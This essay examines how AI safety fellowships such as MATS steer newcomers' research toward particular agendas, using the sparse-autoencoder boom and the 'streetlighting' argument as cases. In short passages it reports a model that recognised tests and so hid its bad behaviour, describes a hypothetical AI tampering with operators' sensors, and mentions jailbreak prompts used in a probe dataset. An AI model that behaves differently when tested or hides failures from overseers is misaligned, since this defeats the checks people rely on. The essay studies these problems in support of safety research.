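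Many applicants seem flexible about what they work on. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 people who applied to particular streams, more than the 804 in MATS's other count. Of the 1,059, 56% applied to at least six streams, and 82 applied to 20 or more. Among those who applied to one or two streams, 5.5% were ranked, compared with 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20.

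MATS attributes this mainly to stronger applicants applying more widely. But in a statistical model that included both factors, the number of streams applied to had a larger coefficient (0.28) than the applicant's score (0.19). Applying widely may therefore help in itself, which would favor people willing to work on whatever has an opening.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS gives empirical applicants standardized tests of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams. The final matching uses rankings from both applicants and mentors. Applicants can still choose only from the streams that earlier decisions left available.

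### When fellows become mentors

Founder effects could last long after the original mentors leave, because some fellows go on to mentor others. In a simple hypothetical model, a program has ten mentors, two of whom work on interpretability. Each new mentor is a former fellow who adopts the agenda of a randomly chosen existing mentor. No mentors leave or join from outside.

The first new mentor has a 20% chance of working on interpretability. If they do, interpretability's share rises to 3 in 11, or 27%, and the next new mentor is more likely to choose it. If not, the share falls to 2 in 11, or 18%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 20%, and the expected share stays at 20% at every later step.

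The actual share can end up far from 20%, however. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, and the standard deviation of the long-run share is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / (10 + 1)) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points

Interpretability has about a 23% chance of settling below 10% of mentors and about a 20% chance of settling above 30%. Neither outcome would be evidence of how useful interpretability is. Half of the variance in its final share comes from the first ten new mentors. If the program had started with 20 interpretability mentors out of 100, the standard deviation of that share would have been only 4 percentage points. Informal choices therefore matter most when a program is small, as MATS was when Kidd picked people whose work he had read.

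Now suppose that each interpretability mentor takes twice as many fellows as each of the others, and that every fellow is equally likely to become a mentor. The chance that the first new mentor works on interpretability rises from 20% to 33% (4 out of 12). The expected share of mentors working on interpretability no longer stays constant, but rises to nearly 30% by the time there are 20 mentors and more than half by 100. The twofold difference is realistic, since interpretability mentors took twice as many fellows each as governance mentors in winter 2024-25.

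Unlike the model, real programs can recruit mentors from outside. If half of all new mentors came from outside with a fixed mix of agendas, the program would eventually settle at that mix, whatever its starting point. MATS has also pushed against this kind of growth. Interpretability's share of its fellows fell between the winters of 2023-24 and 2024-25, even though Nanda had been training large groups. But MATS can't do the same for other programs, and Kidd says many of its fellows have gone on to mentor at SPAR or at AI Safety Camp, another program with mentored projects. A program that needs mentors and has few applicants would be more exposed to this sort of copying.

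### Funders

Programs also depend on their funders. In 2023, MATS acknowledged that its funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors. It largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative research. Rocket and colleagues add that a cohort's size depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors.

Funders also influenced which projects lasted. Fellows generally needed outside money to continue into the extension after winter 2023-24, and MATS treated a grant as an independent judgment of their research. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received grants. A project the fund rejected could therefore end after ten weeks even if the fellow's mentor wanted it to continue.

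The more lasting influence may be indirect. Kidd told Haimes that he had tried to understand how Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, decided what to fund. He then built MATS's advisory committee from the experts it consulted or would consult. Coefficient Giving liked the system and increased its funding. Haimes said this was a warning sign, because MATS seemed to be choosing mentors based on where its money came from.

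Kidd disagreed. He said that Coefficient Giving had discussed the kinds of research it wanted early on, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen its mentors without consulting it. In his experience, other funders were more selective about topics, partly because they were looking for good work that Coefficient Giving had missed.

Kidd's answer addresses the worry about interference, but not the worry about shared mistakes. A funder doesn't need to veto mentors if the program already takes advice from the same people as the funder. If the program and the funder both favor an agenda, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than two independent judgments would be. Kidd also mentioned asking the committee which organizations and agendas are best, as one way to assess where alumni end up. If the advisors were wrong about an agenda, the same error could affect which mentors MATS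 accepts, which programs get money, and which alumni count as successes.

### Employers

MATS also looks at what employers want. In early 2024 it interviewed 31 experts, including researchers, funders and leaders of organizations, and sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are good at running experiments quickly and learning from the results. Connectors link theory with experiment and come up with new lines of research. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to follow the work but are most useful as managers and communicators.

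Safety teams at the leading AI companies mostly wanted iterators, because they had more experiments planned than people to run them. Small organizations wanted iterators too, while those with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Hardly anyone was looking for connectors. MATS thought this was because most small organizations form around one founder's idea and need people to carry it out. Funders of independent researchers likewise said they would prefer more proposals on a few established directions to many speculative ones. MATS decided to favor iterators in its selection.

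This doesn't have to narrow the range of topics, because iterators could work on many different agendas. But they need an agenda that already exists, so a program that trains mostly iterators will tend to enlarge established agendas more than it starts new ones. A reader of the 2024 findings pointed out that the method is biased, because asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The method leaves out organizations that haven't been founded yet.

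The later talent study partly addresses this. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more routine experimental work. MATS added that, for the field as a whole, training people who can set new agendas may be worth more than adding people to existing ones. The study summarizes impressions from interviews at organizations that MATS selected, so it is better evidence of what established employers think than of what the field needs.

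It also found that employers have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they prefer people who need little supervision. They are most persuaded by having worked with the candidate, or by a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Fellowships provide this evidence, so a mentor's opinion matters well beyond the program, and fellows have a reason to choose an agenda whose mentors are well known to employers.

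In winter 2023-24, the three organizations that fellows most wanted to see at a careers fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash suspected that some people want to join these companies because of their research, while others choose that research because they want to work there.

### Do programs cause the concentration?

MATS clearly influences the topics of its own cohorts. If it had followed the supply of mentors, interpretability would have remained its largest track in winter 2024-25, since that track had the most would-be mentors. Applicant interest also favored interpretability in summer 2026. According to MATS's figures, it drew about 76 applicants per stream, even without counting Nanda's stream, compared with 64 for dangerous-capability evaluations and 48 for control and oversight. In both cases, MATS supported more research in control, oversight and evaluations than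 mentor supply or applicant interest would have suggested.

That rules out the simplest defense, which is that a program just passes on what mentors and applicants want. MATS decided that control and evaluations mattered, but others helped determine which choices looked sensible. Its advisors worked on both topics, and so did the AI companies and safety organizations that hire its alumni.

MATS's effect on the field as a whole is harder to establish, because it depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023-24 fellows what they would have done without MATS. 24% expected to do independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% expected to work at a technology company outside alignment and 13% to take classes. These are guesses from one cohort, but they suggest that MATS drew many of its fellows from outside safety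 research. If someone who would otherwise have written ordinary software takes up interpretability, its share of the field rises, but the number of people working on other topics, such as agent foundations, stays the same.

When MATS turns down a mentor, newcomers may still be trained in that mentor's agenda elsewhere. Some mentors said they would have mentored for another program if they hadn't been at MATS, and Kidd shares the names of good applicants he rejects with other programs. MATS's cuts to interpretability could therefore have moved some of that mentoring to those programs. Sharing names can also spread MATS's judgments, because its advisors have already filtered the list.

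MATS has directly contributed a modest amount to the literature, a little over 215 publications in four years by its own count. Silva's study counted 2,182 safety papers at conferences, excluding the workshops and preprints where many fellows publish. Even if all 215 MATS papers had been in that count and all had been about interpretability, removing them would lower interpretability's share only from 35% to 28%, so MATS papers alone can't explain why interpretability is so common.

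The effect on small or new agendas could be much larger. Control, for example, was almost absent from those conference papers, so a handful of fellows could noticeably change how much control work gets done. Programs can also help start an agenda. One MATS mentor said the biggest effect of their mentoring was the line of work on steering vectors, a form of activation engineering. That work came out of an earlier MATS cohort, and other researchers could then take it up without attending the program.

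MATS could test its influence more directly by following applicants whom two streams on different agendas both ranked highly. Which stream these applicants joined would depend partly on how many places each had. If, two years later, most were still working on the agenda of the stream they joined, that would be strong evidence that the program shapes what people work on. If many had returned to the agenda they ranked first, the placement would have mattered much less.

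## Did programs send too many people into sparse-autoencoder research?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case of newcomers following a few mentors into one method. An SAE is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In 2023 and 2024, many mechanistic interpretability researchers hoped that SAEs would let people identify the concepts a model was using. By 2025, some of the method's main supporters believed the field had put too much work into it. One of them, Neel Nanda, had by then mentored about 50 junior researchers.

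### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts that list represents. They can't assign one concept to each number, because a model seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers. Instead, each concept seems to have its own mixture of many numbers, called a direction. These directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

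An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has a dictionary of directions, each one unit long, and gives each direction a strength that is either zero or positive. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding up the results gives a reconstruction of the activation:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, d₁ is the first direction in the dictionary and f₁ is its strength. (Most SAEs also add a constant, which doesn't matter here.) Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that sets their strengths, to make this loss as small as possible over many activations:

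loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation, x, and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct each activation from thousands of directions at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

Suppose an activation is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for food and (0.6, 0.8) for French restaurants. The SAE can reproduce the activation exactly either with Paris at strength 3 and food at strength 4, for a total strength of 7, or with French restaurants alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the single direction.

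The same example shows how an SAE can go wrong. If λ is 2, the lowest loss comes from setting the strength of French restaurants to 4 instead of 5. The reconstruction is then off by 1, but the loss falls from 10 to 1 + 8 = 9. A heavy penalty therefore makes concepts look weaker than they are. A more serious problem arises if the model was really representing Paris and food separately. The SAE would still pick out French restaurants, and the perfect reconstruction would not reveal the mistake.

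The directions come without names, so researchers name each one by looking at the text that activates it, or have a language model do this. Automation matters because the dictionaries are so large. Google DeepMind trained some with about 131,000 directions for a single layer of one model.

### Why it looked promising

SAEs appealed to researchers mainly because they need no labeled examples. Someone who trains a detector for deception must know in advance what to look for, whereas a good SAE dictionary might contain concepts that nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that its team had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability research far easier.

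Early results were encouraging. Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, published influential SAE papers in 2023, and researchers then found that the method also worked on leading models. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up the strength of a direction for the bridge. This was good evidence that the direction affected the model's behavior and didn't just happen to be active when the bridge came up, but it wasn't evidence that an SAE was the best way to find such a direction.

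SAEs also gave researchers plenty to do, because anyone could propose a new design and compare it with older ones by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Gated SAEs, for example, reduced the tendency to underestimate how strongly concepts were active. BatchTopK SAEs replaced the sparsity penalty with a limit on the average number of active directions.

### The part programs played

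MATS was involved in sparse-autoencoder (SAE) research from the start. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the two influential papers of that year, and it acknowledges that MATS "greatly helped" Hoagy Cunningham, the first author. Two of the other authors had grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. Another, Lee Sharkey, was a MATS mentor and had co-written a 2022 forum post on using SAEs to deal with superposition.

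Anthropic published the paper *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Less than two months later, it was on the reading list for Nanda's training stage at MATS. According to Rocket and colleagues, Nanda admitted 30 people to this month-long online course and then chose 10 of them for the main program. Another group audited the course with no chance of continuing. Twenty-four trainees received stipends of $4,800 and 15 took part without one, so there must have been at least nine auditors.

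For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, heard lectures on SAEs and other core techniques, read papers together, and programmed in pairs. They also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, which largely determined who advanced to the main program. Successful pairs continued their sprint projects there. A pair could therefore spend months on a topic they chose after three weeks of learning from Nanda.

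In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso was well placed to notice this because he mentored at MATS that same winter. But he also says he didn't follow the excitement at its height in 2024, so his explanation is only an informed impression.

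A count of SAE papers by program fellows would be better evidence, but the published totals don't separate them. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda reported supervising more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences over three years. Even if all 15 conference papers had been about SAEs, they would have made up only about 2% of the roughly 760 interpretability papers in Silva's conference count. Their share of SAE papers would be higher, since SAEs were only one part of interpretability.

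The number of fellows was also fairly small. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he took on about eight fellows every six months. At that rate, and counting the 10 from the first winter, about 26 people joined his stream in the three cohorts between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's negative results of March 2025. If each cohort's training stage had about 30 people, roughly 90 went through training, though not all of them worked on SAEs.

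Programs could have had more influence through the tools and teaching that other people used. Joseph Bloom was one of Nanda's fellows in winter 2023-24. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with SAEs. He then mentored at LASR Labs, passing on his own mentor's topic. But his LASR project, *A is for Absorption*, studied a flaw in SAEs called feature absorption, in which a general direction such as "starts with A" stays inactive on some words because directions for those particular words represent that information instead. A researcher who relied on the general direction would miss those words.

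Nanda also told Wiblin that he thinks newcomers crowd into mechanistic interpretability because its problems are unusually enticing to a certain kind of person, and because it has better teaching materials and entry points than newer areas such as AI control. He had produced many of those materials himself. He still wanted more people in interpretability, but advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

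### Losing to a simpler method

By late 2024, SAE researchers were getting better and better reconstructions but had little evidence that the method was useful. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on a practical task, helping to detect users who were asking a chatbot for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are among the simplest tools in the field. To make a linear probe, a researcher collects a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation to separate the two groups. A linear probe can use all of those numbers, while an SAE probe uses only the strengths of a few dictionary directions, or even just one.

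The researchers expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers and might pick up an accidental difference between the two groups of training prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to do so.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the test on unfamiliar material had 3,850. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, such as asking it to play a character with no morals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

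The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that used a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 directions could, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

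To check whether the SAEs were losing relevant information, the team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the additional chat training. The reconstructions had left out information that mattered for recognizing harmful requests in a new form.

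The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the test. One of the best SAE directions for separating the two groups seemed to be about question marks, and only the harmless group had contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar differences before the final comparison. The fixes also helped the linear probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, although others had found that simpler methods could catch the same sort of flaw.

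This was only one task, and Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat other methods at it, since "harmful intent" might be a fuzzy judgment that doesn't reduce to a few concepts. They changed their minds about SAEs because several other tests had produced similar results, including attempts to use SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer models' behavior. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, good uses should not be so hard to find. They stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

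One of those other tests came partly from Nanda's own stream. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried SAE probes in conditions that should have suited them, such as having few labeled examples. Joshua Engels had been one of Nanda's fellows, and Nanda was an author. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit they "really wanted SAEs to win". They had repeatedly been misled by promising results until they looked harder for a good simple method to compare with.

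Later research also cast doubt on the usual measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested SAEs on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of those features. A new design could therefore improve on the usual measure without getting closer to the concepts in the model.

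### Who drove the enthusiasm?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on people more powerful than program mentors. According to Transformer, he called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published two months after DeepMind's results, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had brought almost no returns. They recommended representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons instead of breaking a model into small parts.

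Hendrycks had an interest in the outcome because he had helped develop representation engineering. But the DeepMind results support his position on the technical question. Linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations) are much closer to his approach than to SAEs.

Hendrycks's explanation for the enthusiasm is harder to accept in full. Anthropic clearly mattered, because it published *Towards Monosemanticity* and its earlier work on superposition had defined the problem SAEs were meant to solve. Grantmakers also supported some of the first SAE researchers. But DeepMind competes with Anthropic and doesn't depend on those grants, and its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs too. The team says it did so because the method might have worked. To support his explanation, Hendrycks would need evidence that funders turned down other good interpretability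 proposals, or that researchers chose SAEs to please funders.

Transformer reports a different complaint from academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They were frustrated with eager trainees who "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Many of these academics had been studying the insides of language models for years before the mechanistic interpretability community took an interest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the area, describes the same clash and includes that community's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight than the older methods.

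*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this split through the different uses of the word "mechanistic." In the strictest sense, mechanistic research must make a claim about what causes a model's behavior, but people also use the word for any study of a model's internals, or for the work of one community. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why NLP researchers adopted the label anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In their account, student demand drew academics toward the topic. If so, training programs could have affected universities by producing more people who wanted to study it.

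The history of SAEs partly supports the NLP complaint. Linear probes were a standard tool in NLP long before 2023, and a reviewer from that field might have asked for a comparison early on. The part of the complaint about academic venues fits Nanda's stream less well. By 2025 he could say that his typical fellow published at least one paper at a top machine-learning conference as joint first author, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at one. Publishing at a conference doesn't prove that someone has read the older literature, but it exposes their work to reviewers who may have.

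### The change of direction

In December 2025, DeepMind's team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped, because it measured reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on useful tasks.

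The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of bad behavior had fallen to 0%, but this was because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't do better despite all the work that had gone into them.

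Nanda changed what he asked of applicants accordingly. In his 2025 call he still set them a research task, now of about 12 hours, but told them to start with the obvious method. He warned that SAEs were useful but "easy to waste effort using" when something simpler would do. He was now pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, and preferred practical uses of interpretability that held up against other methods and studies of a model's broad behavior. About 32 people would go on to a five-week online stage, and about eight of those to the main program.

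DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised the same arrangement for the next round. By then, projects in his stream no longer had to involve a model's internals. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him at DeepMind, offered a separate MATS stream on testing interpretability techniques against simple alternatives, a skill that had been scarce during the SAE boom.

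Research on SAEs continued. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), for example, proposes another change to SAE training. DeepMind still recommends SAEs for exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. SAEs have helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model, and discover that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. When a researcher already has a specific concept in mind, DeepMind thinks collecting examples of it and using a simpler method is usually better.

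### A bad bet or a healthy correction?

The case against the programs is that dozens of people began their careers on a method that a few mentors had chosen. That number is plausible if it includes trainees and fellows in other programs, but Nanda's stream probably had fewer than 30 fellows in this period. The choice did not obviously harm their careers. By August 2025, seven of Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two were leading teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of what they had learned, such as how to run experiments on a model's internals, applied equally well to probes and steering.

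Nanda chose those highlights himself, however, and even fellows who went on to good careers might have done more useful work on something else. He named control as a more neglected area, and some of his fellows would probably have been good at it.

DeepMind's experienced researchers also chose to work on SAEs, which makes it harder to argue that SAEs appealed only to impressionable newcomers. But Nanda led the DeepMind team and trained the fellows, so the two groups' choices weren't independent. If he was too hopeful about SAEs, both groups probably were too.

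The defense is that the field corrected itself quickly. DeepMind published its negative results about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Nanda had changed his instructions to applicants within two years of that paper. People who had helped popularize SAEs did much of the work that exposed their limits, and program participants contributed. Researchers who have spent years on a method often defend it for much longer. MATS had also planned to reduce interpretability's share of its mentors in 2024, before most of the negative results came out.

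Both readings are partly right, but the number of people seems less of a problem than what they were doing. It makes sense for a few dozen people to try a method that might transform a field, but less sense for so many of them to refine it before anyone has checked that it beats the obvious alternative. The ten fellows of winter 2023-24 worked in pairs, so assigning one pair to compare SAEs with linear probes would have used a fifth of the stream. The SAEs available then were cruder, so a poor result would have been less conclusive than it was in 2025, but it could still have directed later fellows toward the right questions a year sooner.

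A commenter on *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post about Hendrycks's criticism, made a similar distinction. The commenter had little interest in more papers that applied SAEs to a new model or problem without a comparison, but fixing known flaws and testing SAEs against strong alternatives still seemed worthwhile to them.

Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. People now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else. He agrees that the reconstructions are poor, accounting for only about 80% of the variation in activations, and says SAEs didn't help at all in his own research. But he thinks finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Researchers can also work around the errors by including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as a separate item when they trace how a model reached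 an answer. If that item matters to the answer, they know the SAE missed something relevant.

The people Garriga-Alonso describes had gone further than DeepMind, which said that SAEs were not useless and that some people should keep working on them. If newcomers heard only that Nanda had moved on, they may have been following his lead when they left SAEs, much as others had when they took them up. The new approach could also become a fashion. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks will favor methods that score well over methods that help people understand models. In his 2025 call, Nanda welcomed surprising ideas but said he would be more excited by applications that matched his current interests, so his fellows' topics will probably keep changing when his do.

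## Do short programs favor quick results over harder problems?

A program's short length could narrow its research even if its mentors had broad interests. Fellows have about three months to produce something, and some problems yield nothing in that time. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that pressures like this have shaped the whole field. Wentworth, who had mentored at MATS, thought most AI safety researchers were "streetlighting", or working on problems because they were tractable rather than because solving them mattered most. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

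### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who enter the field through MATS, AI Safety Camp or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge answers they couldn't have assessed alone. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she isn't making progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and thinks he is making progress, so he continues.

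The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. The problems that most need solving are so hard that a newcomer usually has nothing to show after a few months.
2. Easier problems yield something tangible in the same time.
3. It is very difficult to measure how much a piece of research improves humanity's chances, but easy to see whether it has produced anything, so researchers and funders go by output.
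4. People on easier problems therefore stay and get funded, while people on hard ones switch topics, burn out or lose their funding.
5. Most of the field ends up on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth's account doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He believes they aren't, but that is a separate premise, which he assumes here and defends in other essays. Someone could therefore accept all five steps and still think the outcome harmless.

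How much short programs favor easy problems depends heavily on how often people have to show results. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In any three months, someone on a hard problem has a 20% chance of producing something visible, and someone on an easy problem has an 80% chance. Funders check every three months, and half of those with nothing new to show leave. After nine months, 36 people remain on easy problems and 11 on hard ones, so 77% of those remaining work on easy problems. If funders checked only once, after nine months, and counted anything produced in that time, 50 people would remain on easy problems and 37 on hard ones, and the easy share would be 57%.

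One commenter on the essay disputed the example, arguing that the known theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out a workable patchwork of methods, so Alice may have given up at the first obstacle and Bob's toy results may have been useful. Others suggested publishing failures. If Alice published her reasons for giving up, she would save the next person several months and have something to show a funder.

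### Flinching

Wentworth also makes a psychological claim, which could be false even if the selection argument is right. In Wentworth's example, Carol is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its operators rely on, hiding the failures they need to learn from. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may tell herself that the easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never questions the switch, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

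Selection would affect even people who were entirely honest with themselves, and someone with ten years of guaranteed funding could still flinch from harder problems. Longer grants would therefore help Alice but not Carol. For Carol's problem, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they would see a way to start.

The evidence that people avoid harder problems is mostly personal impressions. One commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years, thought the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work. Another doubted that people avoid hard problems, since pointing out a new difficulty tends to earn respect. This commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked good for the main problem, but was talking about people at established organizations and allowed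 that "MATS-land" might be very different.

The claim is also hard to test as Wentworth states it. He says a person argued out of one rationalization will promptly find another. A researcher's good defense of their topic would then look the same as a bad excuse unless someone assessed the defense on its merits, which Wentworth deliberately avoids doing in the essay. The selection claim is easier to check because it predicts who will stay in the field and what they will work on.

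### What fellows have to produce

The evidence on which program features might favor quick results over harder problems comes only from MATS. In summer 2023, its main research phase lasted about eight weeks. Fellows each submitted a research plan halfway through and presented their projects in ten-minute talks at the end.

Requiring a plan after a month favors projects whose next steps a newcomer can list by then. Alice would have struggled to write such a plan. Many fellows also reused parts of their plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and MATS considered both the plan's grade and any outside funding when deciding who could continue. Work from the first month could therefore affect whether a project got four more months.

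But fellows also had to explain in the plan why their work mattered, by describing the danger behind the project and how the research would reduce it. The average grade was 74 out of 100, and fellows tended to lose the most points on those sections and do better at describing the research itself. That fits Wentworth's picture of people who understand what they are doing better than why they are doing it, though explaining how a small project might prevent a catastrophe is hard for any beginner. Closing talks could earn 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why, and 20 for style, and the average was 86.

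Fellows also feel a need to publish when they finish. In MATS's surveys, 60% to 75% of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the program. In summer 2023, more fellows named it at the end than at the start, perhaps because they had learned what employers expect. One junior researcher who commented on Wentworth's essay called the result a "paper grind". The commenter thought that one good paper brings useful credibility, but that almost all junior researchers have incentives to keep grinding for too long. The commenter had stopped, and would have done so sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. This is only one person's experience, but it directly supports the third step of the argument. Employers have added to the pressure by mostly wanting iterators, although The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI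 Safety Research Community* reports that this is starting to change.

Mentors can relax these pressures. Some told their summer 2023 fellows not to spend much time on the plan. Some played down results altogether and encouraged fellows to change projects often so that they would develop better judgment about what to work on. MATS expected to do more good through fellows' later careers than through their research in the program.

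An easy problem may be the right choice for a project that is mainly practice. Students in older sciences spend years on exercises that no serious researcher would work on. One commenter pointed this out when discussing the interpretability projects that newcomers took from Nanda's lists of open problems. But if people never move on from practice problems, they are streetlighting, which means working on what is easy rather than what matters most. Nanda has observed that fellows often want to stay in their project's area, which suggests that some never move on.

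### The case of evaluations

If short programs reward quick results, they should favor work on evaluations, because a researcher can run a new test on a model and have scores within days. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits all hire people to do this work. One of those nonprofits, Apollo Research, grew partly out of MATS.

However, their share of MATS has not risen steadily. It fell from about a third of projects in summer 2023 to 18% of fellows the following winter, then was somewhat higher in later cohorts. MATS counted different things each time, so the small changes mean little. But the program's length barely changed over this period, so it can't explain the larger swings. The choice of mentors is a likelier cause. A three-month limit may exclude some very slow problems, but many topics still fit.

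This tests only part of Wentworth's argument, which is mainly about who remains in the field years later. Testing the rest would require MATS to publish how many alumni from each topic are still doing research and whether they have changed topics.

When MATS published the summer 2023 figures, a commenter thought they partly confirmed the worry that MATS was favoring projects with clear, quick feedback over speculative and neglected ones. Kidd disagreed. He said MATS was principally a program for prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will resemble today's machine-learning systems. In his view, projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. He said MATS supported more speculative agendas mainly because they might lead to a new approach, and as a hedge.

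When another reader asked what the shares should have been, the commenter suggested half the actual shares or even less, especially for evaluations, but admitted it was hard to be confident. That would put evaluations at no more than about a sixth of projects. The next cohort came close to that share, even though MATS had not given anyone more time.

Kidd's point about contact with reality is strong for research in general, since abstract reasoning can go wrong for years before anyone notices. Evaluations get only some of this benefit, because researchers quickly learn how a model behaved on a test but can take much longer to learn whether the test measures the danger they care about. A model may have learned to recognize tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. But Anthropic discovered this through further experiments, which favors Kidd's approach over giving them up.

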